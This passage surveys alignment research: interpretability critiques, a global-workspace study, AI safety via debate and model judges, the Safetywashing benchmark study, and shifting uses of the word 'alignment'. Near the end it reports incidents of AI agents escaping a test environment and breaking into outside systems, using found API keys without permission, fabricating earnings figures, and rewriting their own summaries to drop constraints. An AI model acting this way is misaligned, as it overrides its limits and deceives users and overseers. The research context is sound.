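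*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach may fail both as engineering and as science. Research on a model's internals is expensive, and on practical tests it has to compete with cheaper methods that ignore the internals. If only the research that outperforms those methods continues, researchers will gradually stop asking what they have learned about the model. The paper's example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers warned that it could describe structure that was not there, and that they could not tell which part of an activation had produced a given description. Such a method might improve a test score even if its descriptions of the model's thoughts were false.

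Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection. It warned against optimising too hard for a proxy task and pointed out that finding a planted goal is a practical test of understanding. It also accepted that ambitious reverse engineering might still work and should continue. The critic has only one detailed example, which doesn't show that practical tests generally displace understanding. But the objection is persuasive where researchers don't know what they are looking for. A probe for deception must be trained on examples of deception, and a developer may have no examples of a goal that nobody has thought of.

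Judged by the original rationale, Google DeepMind's decision is nearly the opposite of dilution. The team kept the problem, gave up much of the method and was willing to give up the name. The critic defends the method, hoping that understanding a model will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand.

### The "global workspace" paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study with a purpose further from auditing. It drew on a theory of the brain in which most mental processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part enters a "global workspace", where it becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues argued that language models have something that functions similarly.

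Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). It measures the average effect of the model's activations on its later outputs across many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input. Simonyan and colleagues had used derivatives to connect pixels to a category, and the lens uses them to connect activations to words the model might produce. A method mathematically close to the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers was central to a leading mechanistic project thirteen years later.

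The concepts found this way occupy what the researchers call the J-space, which lies in a band of the model's middle layers. According to a summary by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the activations. Bownds reports that it has all five properties the researchers were looking for in a workspace.

The lens might show an auditor that a model is ready to say "this is a test" even if it leaves that out of its answer. But it detects things the model could put into words, and most of the variation in the model's activations lies outside the J-space. A goal represented outside that space might affect the model's behaviour without ever becoming something it was about to say. The chocolate in the recipes could have come from a habit that works this way.

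Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it isn't an independent replication. The question in their title is about consciousness, whereas an auditor would want to know whether a model can act on a goal that never enters the workspace.

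## Debate: from a training method for honest answers to models judging models, 2018–2026

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. One system answers a question, and a second, equally capable system wins by showing a person what is wrong with the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They arrived at the idea while trying to understand iterated amplification better.

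"AI safety via debate" (2018) ranked tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. For the simplest tasks, a person can label images and train a system to copy the labels. For harder tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, RLHF needs only a person who recognises a good result. Some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Developers could train a system to point out such flaws, but the person would then have to judge whether each alleged flaw is real, and might need another criticism to do so. Debate lets the criticism continue until it reaches something the person can judge.

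### The debate game

Irving and colleagues called the two systems Alice and Bob and gave their game five rules:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses the winner, following an instruction such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing".
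5. The game is zero-sum, so anything that helps one player win hurts the other equally.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one network that improves by playing against itself. This technique, called self-play, had already produced programs that played Go better than any human. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a second network can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the games, much as a reward model does in RLHF.

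Suppose two players debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. That would win her the debate, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one player resigns because they cannot think of anything that would change the judge's mind. A judge who decided after the opening answers would have chosen Bali without considering the passport, and one who decided after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing that the passport could be expedited.

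The players follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that can be said for each place, and a player who abandons that line loses. If Alice had proposed Hawaii instead of mentioning the passport, Bob should have won, because she would have offered no defence of Alaska against Bali.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both players. Irving and colleagues hoped training would bring the players to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone, and that both would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Unlike a lawyer, a player can choose which answer to defend, so neither player has to lie.

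After training, users could take the system's opening answer without watching a debate, because the prospect of a debate during training had shaped how it answered.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

A beginner at Go who cannot tell whether a champion's move is good can watch two equally strong players continue from that move to the end and count the score. Fully justifying the move would require an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues expected a debate to be evidence about a tree of arguments in the same way.

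They made the comparison precise with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need. In place of the human judge they put a fast computer program, H, that answers yes or no. Working alone, H can settle only easy questions. If a player may supply a statement x, H can also settle questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. For example, finding a factor of a very large number may take ages, but once a player names one, H only has to divide. With an opponent who may reply, H can settle any question q that has the form

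∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

This means there is a statement x for which H answers yes, whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets debate settle harder questions. If longer questions are allowed proportionately longer debates, perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time.

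Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can decide a debate. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her numbers must add up to seven. She correctly puts four between 1 and 8, so she has to claim three between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob challenges the second half. She splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 13 to 16. Two more splits leave her defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 splits, and the judge would still only have to check that Alice's counts add up at each split and whether one number is prime.

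Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies. The mathematics assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Many real conclusions also depend on several weak pieces of evidence combined, while a debate follows one line of argument at a time. They admitted that training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerously like training them to deceive. Rewarding both players for honesty would not solve this, because nobody could define honesty in advance and the players might agree on the same lie. They thought it would be fine for a system to admit ignorance when a question was too hard, but "successful lies could be disastrous".

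### Guessing a digit from six pixels

Language models were too weak for real debates in 2018, so the first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from six random bright pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time.

In the debate, both players could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, three each. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which of the two digits was more likely. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the players revealed four pixels in total instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

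The easier choice between two digits instead of ten does not explain the gain. The researchers controlled for this by replaying each image with all nine possible lies and giving the honest player credit only if it beat every one. Requiring the liar to name a digit at the start mattered much more. When the liar could win with whichever wrong digit the judge favoured, the honest player's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

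Lying players were most successful when they claimed that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not show the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. An honest player's chance of winning can therefore depend on what evidence the rules allow.

Instead of training the players, the experiment used a program with full access to the judge to search through possible moves and find nearly the best play for each side. It tested whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but left open whether training would make a system honest. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. In informal games they found lying extremely difficult, though they had not yet run a formal experiment.

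### Copies of a chatbot comparing answers

By 2023, language models could argue in ordinary English, and researchers gave "debate" another use. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the mistakes and invented facts in a chatbot's answers. In their method, several copies of the same model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and updates its own, repeating this step for a few rounds.

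One problem described a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT answered 225 gems and another answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, then to 595 a round later.

Three copies of a model debating for two rounds got 82 per cent of 100 sums right, compared with 67 per cent for a single copy. Accuracy also rose from 77 to 85 per cent on 100 school mathematics problems, and from 64 to 71 per cent on 100 multiple-choice questions in various academic subjects. The copies sometimes reached the right answer even though all of them had started with a wrong one, but they also sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues described the models as rather "agreeable", perhaps because of RLHF, and got better results from instructions that made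 them more stubborn.

In this method, copies of the model cooperate on a single answer, which Irving and colleagues' players had no reason to do. The method has no judge or winner, and it does not change the model's parameters.

### Arguing and voting

Du and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use several copies of a model, which is to let them vote. Majority voting reached 69 per cent on the sums, far below debate, but 81 per cent on the school problems, which is within the margin of error of debate's 85. If three copies were each right 77 per cent of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 87 per cent of the time. Voting's lower score of 81 suggests that copies of one model often make the same mistake.

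Later comparisons have mostly favoured voting. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues reviewed them in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) and reported that a majority vote over the copies' first answers accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate. Longer debates often lowered accuracy, partly because a copy with the right answer gave it up to join a mistaken consensus. With an equal number of model responses, debate did no better than voting. One workshop study found debate 1.3 percentage points ahead when both methods used the same amount of computation, but the difference was within the study's stated uncertainty.

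Pavlíček and colleagues also ran an experiment with 300 real claims and fixed evidence for each. A single small model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and a vote of five readings by the same model got 196 right. They also tested a "tribunal", in which one role quotes evidence for the claim, another quotes evidence against it, an auditor assesses the quotations, and a program derives the verdict. The tribunal alone reached no verdict on almost half the claims, so it got only 153 to 164 right, depending on which models filled the roles. Using the tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single model's verdict elsewhere got 195 right, at about the same cost as the vote.

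For a developer who wants more accurate answers for the same money, voting is probably a better first choice than debate. But this has little bearing on the 2018 proposal, which was meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. If every copy of a system has learned the same persuasive but false answer, the copies will vote for it.

### A model as the judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, addressed a different problem. Standard multiple-choice tests could not detect that chatbots trained on human preferences were pleasing their users more. Asking people to compare answers could, but it was slow and expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4 compare them instead.

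"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested six models on 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the models had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so by this measure it could substitute for a human judge. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 per cent of the time, and two people agreed 81 per cent of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent.

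When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. These people found the reasoning reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. The reasoning may have helped them notice something they had missed, or it may simply have been persuasive. For questions of taste, there is no correct answer that could show which explanation is right.

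The judges also had faults unrelated to quality:

- **Order.** When the researchers swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65 per cent of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24 per cent.
- **Length.** The researchers padded numbered lists by repeating every item in other words. Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time.
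- **Wrong answers on the page.** GPT-4 accepted incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including at least one problem it could solve when asked separately. When it worked out its own solution beforehand and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

Later models have had the same difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 56.57 per cent on the hard comparisons in *JudgeBench* (2024), where random guessing would score about 50. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) still lists several known weaknesses of model judges, including a preference for longer answers, a preference for answers in particular positions, inconsistency, and sensitivity to how instructions are worded.

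Pavlíček and colleagues cite research finding that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. A judge built from the same kind of model as the system it supervises may therefore miss important errors that both models tend to make.

Such faults do more damage when a judge's verdicts are used in training, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes the language-model judge as a practical method for "preference-based alignment" as well as for evaluation. A chatbot trained on the verdicts of a judge that favours padded lists will learn to pad its lists, just as OpenAI's summarisation models could exploit a reward model's bias towards longer summaries. Debate as a safety method has the same weakness, because the debaters learn whatever persuades their judge.

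### Common descent or a common word

| | Safety debate (Irving and colleagues) | Multi-agent debate (Du and colleagues) | Language-model judge (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | A person, or a network that predicts the person's verdict | Nobody; the copies revise their answers until they agree | A strong language model |
| Does the method train the debaters? | Yes, through self-play | No | It has no debaters, only answers to compare |
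| Do they compete? | Yes, in a zero-sum game | No, they work towards a shared answer | The answers compete, but the models do not reply to each other |
| Is the judge weaker? | Yes, by design | There is no judge | Usually not; GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study |
| What do researchers measure? | Whether the honest side wins | Accuracy of the final answer | Agreement with human preferences |

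Du and colleagues credited their inspiration to *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. They knew the 2018 paper and called it the work "most similar" to theirs, but noted that it relied on people to assess the debates. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a more continuous history, in which the game between two agents "became" the procedure where copies read each other's answers and revise. Du and colleagues' account is better evidence of where their idea came from, and it suggests that two separate ideas came to share a name and that later writers merged their histories.

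*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on recommending unexpected products to shoppers, lists Irving and colleagues' work under "Multiagent Debate", among approaches that improve reasoning and factual accuracy by having language models communicate. Its summary mentions verifying the safety of powerful AI but leaves out the weaker human judge. This dilutes the original idea slightly, because it credits Irving and colleagues with the later purpose of improving models' reasoning and accuracy. Multi-agent debate itself is a weaker example of dilution, because its inventors seem to have used the same word and a roughly similar format without setting out to adopt the safety proposal.

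The language-model judge is even less connected to the 2018 paper, which Zheng and colleagues do not cite. Their method replaced human evaluators and drew on the literature about chatbots and RLHF. Irving and colleagues had also wanted a network to stand in for human judges, but their aim was to save time, and they expected the network to be less capable than the debaters.

Other researchers have since combined the formats. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used small language models to decide whether a chatbot had been tricked into giving a harmful answer. One model criticises the answer, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. The method scored 0.73 for agreement with human labels, against 0.76 for GPT-4o judging alone, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It cost less than half as much.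 The method closely resembles the 2018 game and concerns safety, but nobody trains the debaters, the judge is no weaker than they are, and the main appeal is the lower cost.

### Tests with a judge who knows less

Some researchers kept working on the original problem. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treated debate as a way to take advice safely from highly capable systems, and examined when the rules would reward honesty. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic traced his programme of human-moderated debates between AI systems to the 2018 paper. He hoped that whenever people relied on an answer, someone would have fully understood why it was correct.

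In early experiments from 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate in answering questions about a text they had not read. A 2023 study found that debate did help judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a similar task. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not seen the story, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations came from it. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

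| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Consultancy matters because it resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a consultant but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. The result is the best experimental support so far for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The setting was favourable, though, because the judge could have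 understood the story but hadn't read it, and the debaters had little chance of passing off an invented quotation.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate under less favourable conditions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and questions about images, and most of the judges were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. But when the judge could see everything and was only less capable, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

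That last comparison is closer to the future Irving and colleagues had in mind, so the result counts against debate as it stands. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. They also found that judges were as easily convinced when a consultant chose to defend a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. When a debater chose its answer, having an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly less willing to accept right ones. Training feedback from debate would therefore be less likely than feedback from consultancy to reinforce a system's existing mistakes.

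The point of the original proposal was to train debaters through the game, but neither of these experiments did so. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, and found that this training made judges more accurate. It is still unknown what happens when the debaters are far more capable than anyone who could check the result.

### Arguments nobody can refute

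In the prime-counting game, Bob can count the primes himself, so he always knows which half of the range contains the lie. In other debates, a dishonest player could build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, after it arose unplanned in her experiments.

Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument that a new reactor design is safe. Each step looks 99 per cent likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, so Bob has good reason to doubt the conclusion. But under the rules he must attack a particular step. If just one is false and he can only guess which, he will probably pick a sound one and lose. The lie is then easier to defend than to refute, whereas debate relies on the reverse.

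The 2018 theorem placed no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossibly long time to make its case. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can do better than its opponent within a limited computing time, whatever the opponent does. Their method avoids obfuscated arguments by no longer splitting a claim into smaller and smaller parts. But that splitting is what let a judge settle a question about a million numbers by checking one, so the judge loses this shortcut.

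*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each a probability. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. In the reactor example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99 per cent and still reject the conclusion. He no longer has to find the false step, and if Alice can't find it either, she has no reliable way to beat his estimates.

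An honest Alice may still be unable to establish a true conclusion if it depends on tiny differences in the probabilities. The guarantee that she can make her case therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The paper requires stability "only for usefulness, not safety", because an honest estimator can defeat a false argument without it. This is a strong reply in theory, and it turns a possible disaster into a possible loss of useful answers. In practice, it depends on training an estimator whose probabilities are good enough, and on that training coming close to the ideal play that the proof describes.

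In 2025, researchers at AISI, including Irving, sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and theirs covered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. Before relying on debate, the developer would have to show that the agent had become good at it, that this had made the agent mostly honest, that the agent would stay honest in use, and that the company could tolerate some errors. Khan and colleagues' results support the link between debate and honesty, but only for questions about a story whose text could settle the argument.

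## New names for the old problem, and the old meaning's return, 2022–2026

AISI's researchers called their 2025 sketch an alignment safety case, using "alignment" in its old sense. Other people worried about catastrophe had been losing confidence in the word since at least 2022, when OpenAI was already using it for the training behind InstructGPT.

### Looking for another word

In 2022 Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's first agenda, wrote that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", where each new name for a thing picks up the same unwanted associations as the last, and that he might soon need a new word. He didn't want to go back to "safety", because people took it to mean that a harmless but useless machine would count as success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. He set a low standard for a safe AGI, no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than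 a billion people. He thought that anyone who could meet it with a really powerful system could easily reduce the risk much further. He wanted a name for the larger aim of using AI to bring about a very good future, but didn't propose one.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" was a half-joking answer to the same problem. The name is deliberately clumsy, so that nobody could mistake work on a chatbot's politeness or a car's brakes for it. It also leaves out Soares's good future. One forum member wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, using an easier-to-say variation on "notkilleveryoneism". People still use the term online, but no laboratory seems to have named a team after it.

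"Existential safety" excludes much the same things but sounds more respectable. Krueger still uses the term, but people tend to shorten it to "AI safety", which also covers self-driving cars. He says that by 2026 "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety, although it still covered other concerns. He also says that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that some people responded by switching to "AI security". AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

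In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on aligning systems much more intelligent than people. The term excluded the chatbots the company was already selling. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, but the term remained in use. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger uses it for the concern that present techniques will fail as AI systems get smarter. The systems may learn to trick their overseers, or they may design successors so different that the old techniques no longer apply.

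### Krueger's case for two terms

In 2023, Krueger proposed narrowing "alignment" instead of replacing it. He found people using it for getting AI to do what we want, for getting AI to *try* to do what we want, and for the whole effort to stop AI from causing human extinction. He thought the first use described nearly all AI research and the third implied that alignment was the only way to prevent extinction. He wanted to keep the word for the second, which is Christiano's intent alignment, and to call the larger problem existential safety.

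Krueger gave four reasons for keeping them apart. A moderate improvement in intent alignment may do little for safety and mainly increase demand for AI, as when a coding assistant that ignores fewer instructions wins more customers. Even perfect intent alignment might end badly, because people would still decide how to use the AI. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, the world "might end by noon". Governments and companies can also make extinction less likely by coordinating, which isn't technical work. And some technical work, such as checking whether a system has the values its developers wanted, improves safety without making the system more aligned.

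One participant in the discussion blamed Christiano's narrow definition for the confusion and wanted to return to the broad one. Another doubted that any choice of words would help. This person argued that until the idea of catastrophe became mainstream, people would water down any mainstream term for it, and that even "catastrophic risk" might come to mean accidents that kill dozens.

The sceptic was closer to the truth. The 2025 surveys that treat alignment as one part of post-training use neither Krueger's definition nor the broad one, and Krueger was still trying to clear up the same confusion in 2026.

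### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Whatever the field was called, its work might achieve nothing that a larger model wouldn't achieve anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether this was true of the field's benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

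They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They put the tests on a common scale and combined each model's results into one number,

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where zᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j. A standard technique called principal component analysis chose the weights w, which have a fixed overall size, so that the models' totals differed as much as possible. This one number captured 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores, so it is a reasonable summary of how capable each model was.

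Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With m models and no ties, this is

1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. If the safety ranking ran in exactly the opposite order, the correlation would be −100 per cent.

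For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 40 per cent low.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language-model judge rates the answers more highly | 78.7% |
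| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the answers | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | The model repeats fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model discriminates less when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | The model resists prompts written to trick it | −31.4% |
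| Sycophancy | The model is less inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | The model knows less that would help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, including both of those chosen to represent alignment. Those two also tracked the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could improve its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model.

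Small choices in how to measure a property can have the same effect. One example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds together two things:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

averaged over the confidence levels the model uses. A model that always claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time has perfect calibration and a score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that claims 95 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time is slightly overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which looks much better. The second term rewards it for knowing more. Across the language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while a measure that used only the first term had one of 20.1 per cent.

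Ren and colleagues also found a benchmark used in a way its creators had not intended. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text. Its creators included these for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias, but Google DeepMind had reported higher scores on the clear questions as a safety result.

This is good evidence that some measures no longer measured the problem they were supposed to address. It is weaker evidence about alignment as Soares or Christiano understood it, because Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment. Zheng and colleagues had used both to find out which chatbots people liked, not to detect a system that was hiding its goals. The study therefore shows that popularity with users rises with capability, but it can't show that a capable system's motives improve as well.

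Ren and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research and that measurement should replace it. But they acknowledged that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a reason to build better benchmarks, and deciding what to put in them would require a theory of the danger.

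The sycophancy result even supports the older worry. More capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so scaling made sycophancy worse. Measuring sycophancy is a better test of whether a system serves its overseers or merely pleases them than counting which answers people prefer.

Ren and colleagues' study was too harsh on scalable oversight. Scores on QuALITY correlate very closely with general capability, and the study argued that methods developed on such datasets tend to be general capability work under a new name. It also observed that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" for ways of improving a model's mathematics, which would dilute another safety term. However, Khan and colleagues' debates used QuALITY's stories, and debate helped their judges more than consultancy did. A large model's ability to answer the questions by itself doesn't explain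 that difference.

A correlation across models also can't show what a particular method does to one model, and a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledged. They left out interpretability and hidden behaviours planted in models because neither had well-established benchmarks. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advised researchers to concentrate on safety problems "that aren't solved with scale". A more capable model could do worse on tests for such problems.

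### Alignment tests that better models can fail

By 2025, AI companies had begun to publish tests of this kind in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included an alignment assessment that tested for hidden goals, deception and attempts to undermine safeguards. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, in which researchers had to suppress the model's recognition of tests, had a similar purpose, and neither assessment had much to do with whether users liked the model's answers.

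OpenAI also returned to the older vocabulary. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* records a livestream on 28 October 2025 in which the company divided safety into five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. OpenAI called value alignment the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence, and explained it with the question "What does the AI fundamentally care about?" Russell had used the term "value alignment" in much the same sense in 2014.

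The subject became urgent in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, it failed in ways existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. That same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

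OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In the article, alignment "reduces the likelihood of harmful or unauthorized actions", monitoring detects such actions, and security limits what a system can reach. OpenAI, like Christiano, kept containment separate from alignment, but it defined alignment by what a system does, whereas he defined it by what a system is trying to do.

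Journalists explaining alignment to a wider public didn't settle on one meaning. In mid-September, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* defined it as making sure an AI system "does what is best for humans", which is close to MIRI's 2014 definition. About two weeks later, the newspaper's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described it as training a model "to take reliable actions in intended ways". A system that reliably helps a government persecute a minority would satisfy the second definition but not the first.

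ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explained misalignment as an AI system taking actions that people "didn't intend", and the incidents show how broad that definition is. In one, a user asked for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for software, and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them and presented them as coming from the source the user had requested. An assistant that was trying to help might misjudge which keys it was allowed to use, and Christiano would call it aligned but mistaken. Inventing the figures is much harder to explain as an attempt to give the user what they wanted.

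In another case, an unreleased model that summarised its own work before continuing rewrote the summaries to "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of models editing summaries this way. The company warned that the six reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs, so they can't show whether the problem was growing. Most of the behaviour that OpenAI called misalignment in these reports was unrelated to a chatbot's tone.

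### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI wanted this documentation to eventually become a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, but called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as AI systems improve.

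The safety case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, fix them and penalise models that exploit them. They would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training could not continue. The Indian Express adds that the automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to hide its intentions from the people who monitor that reasoning.

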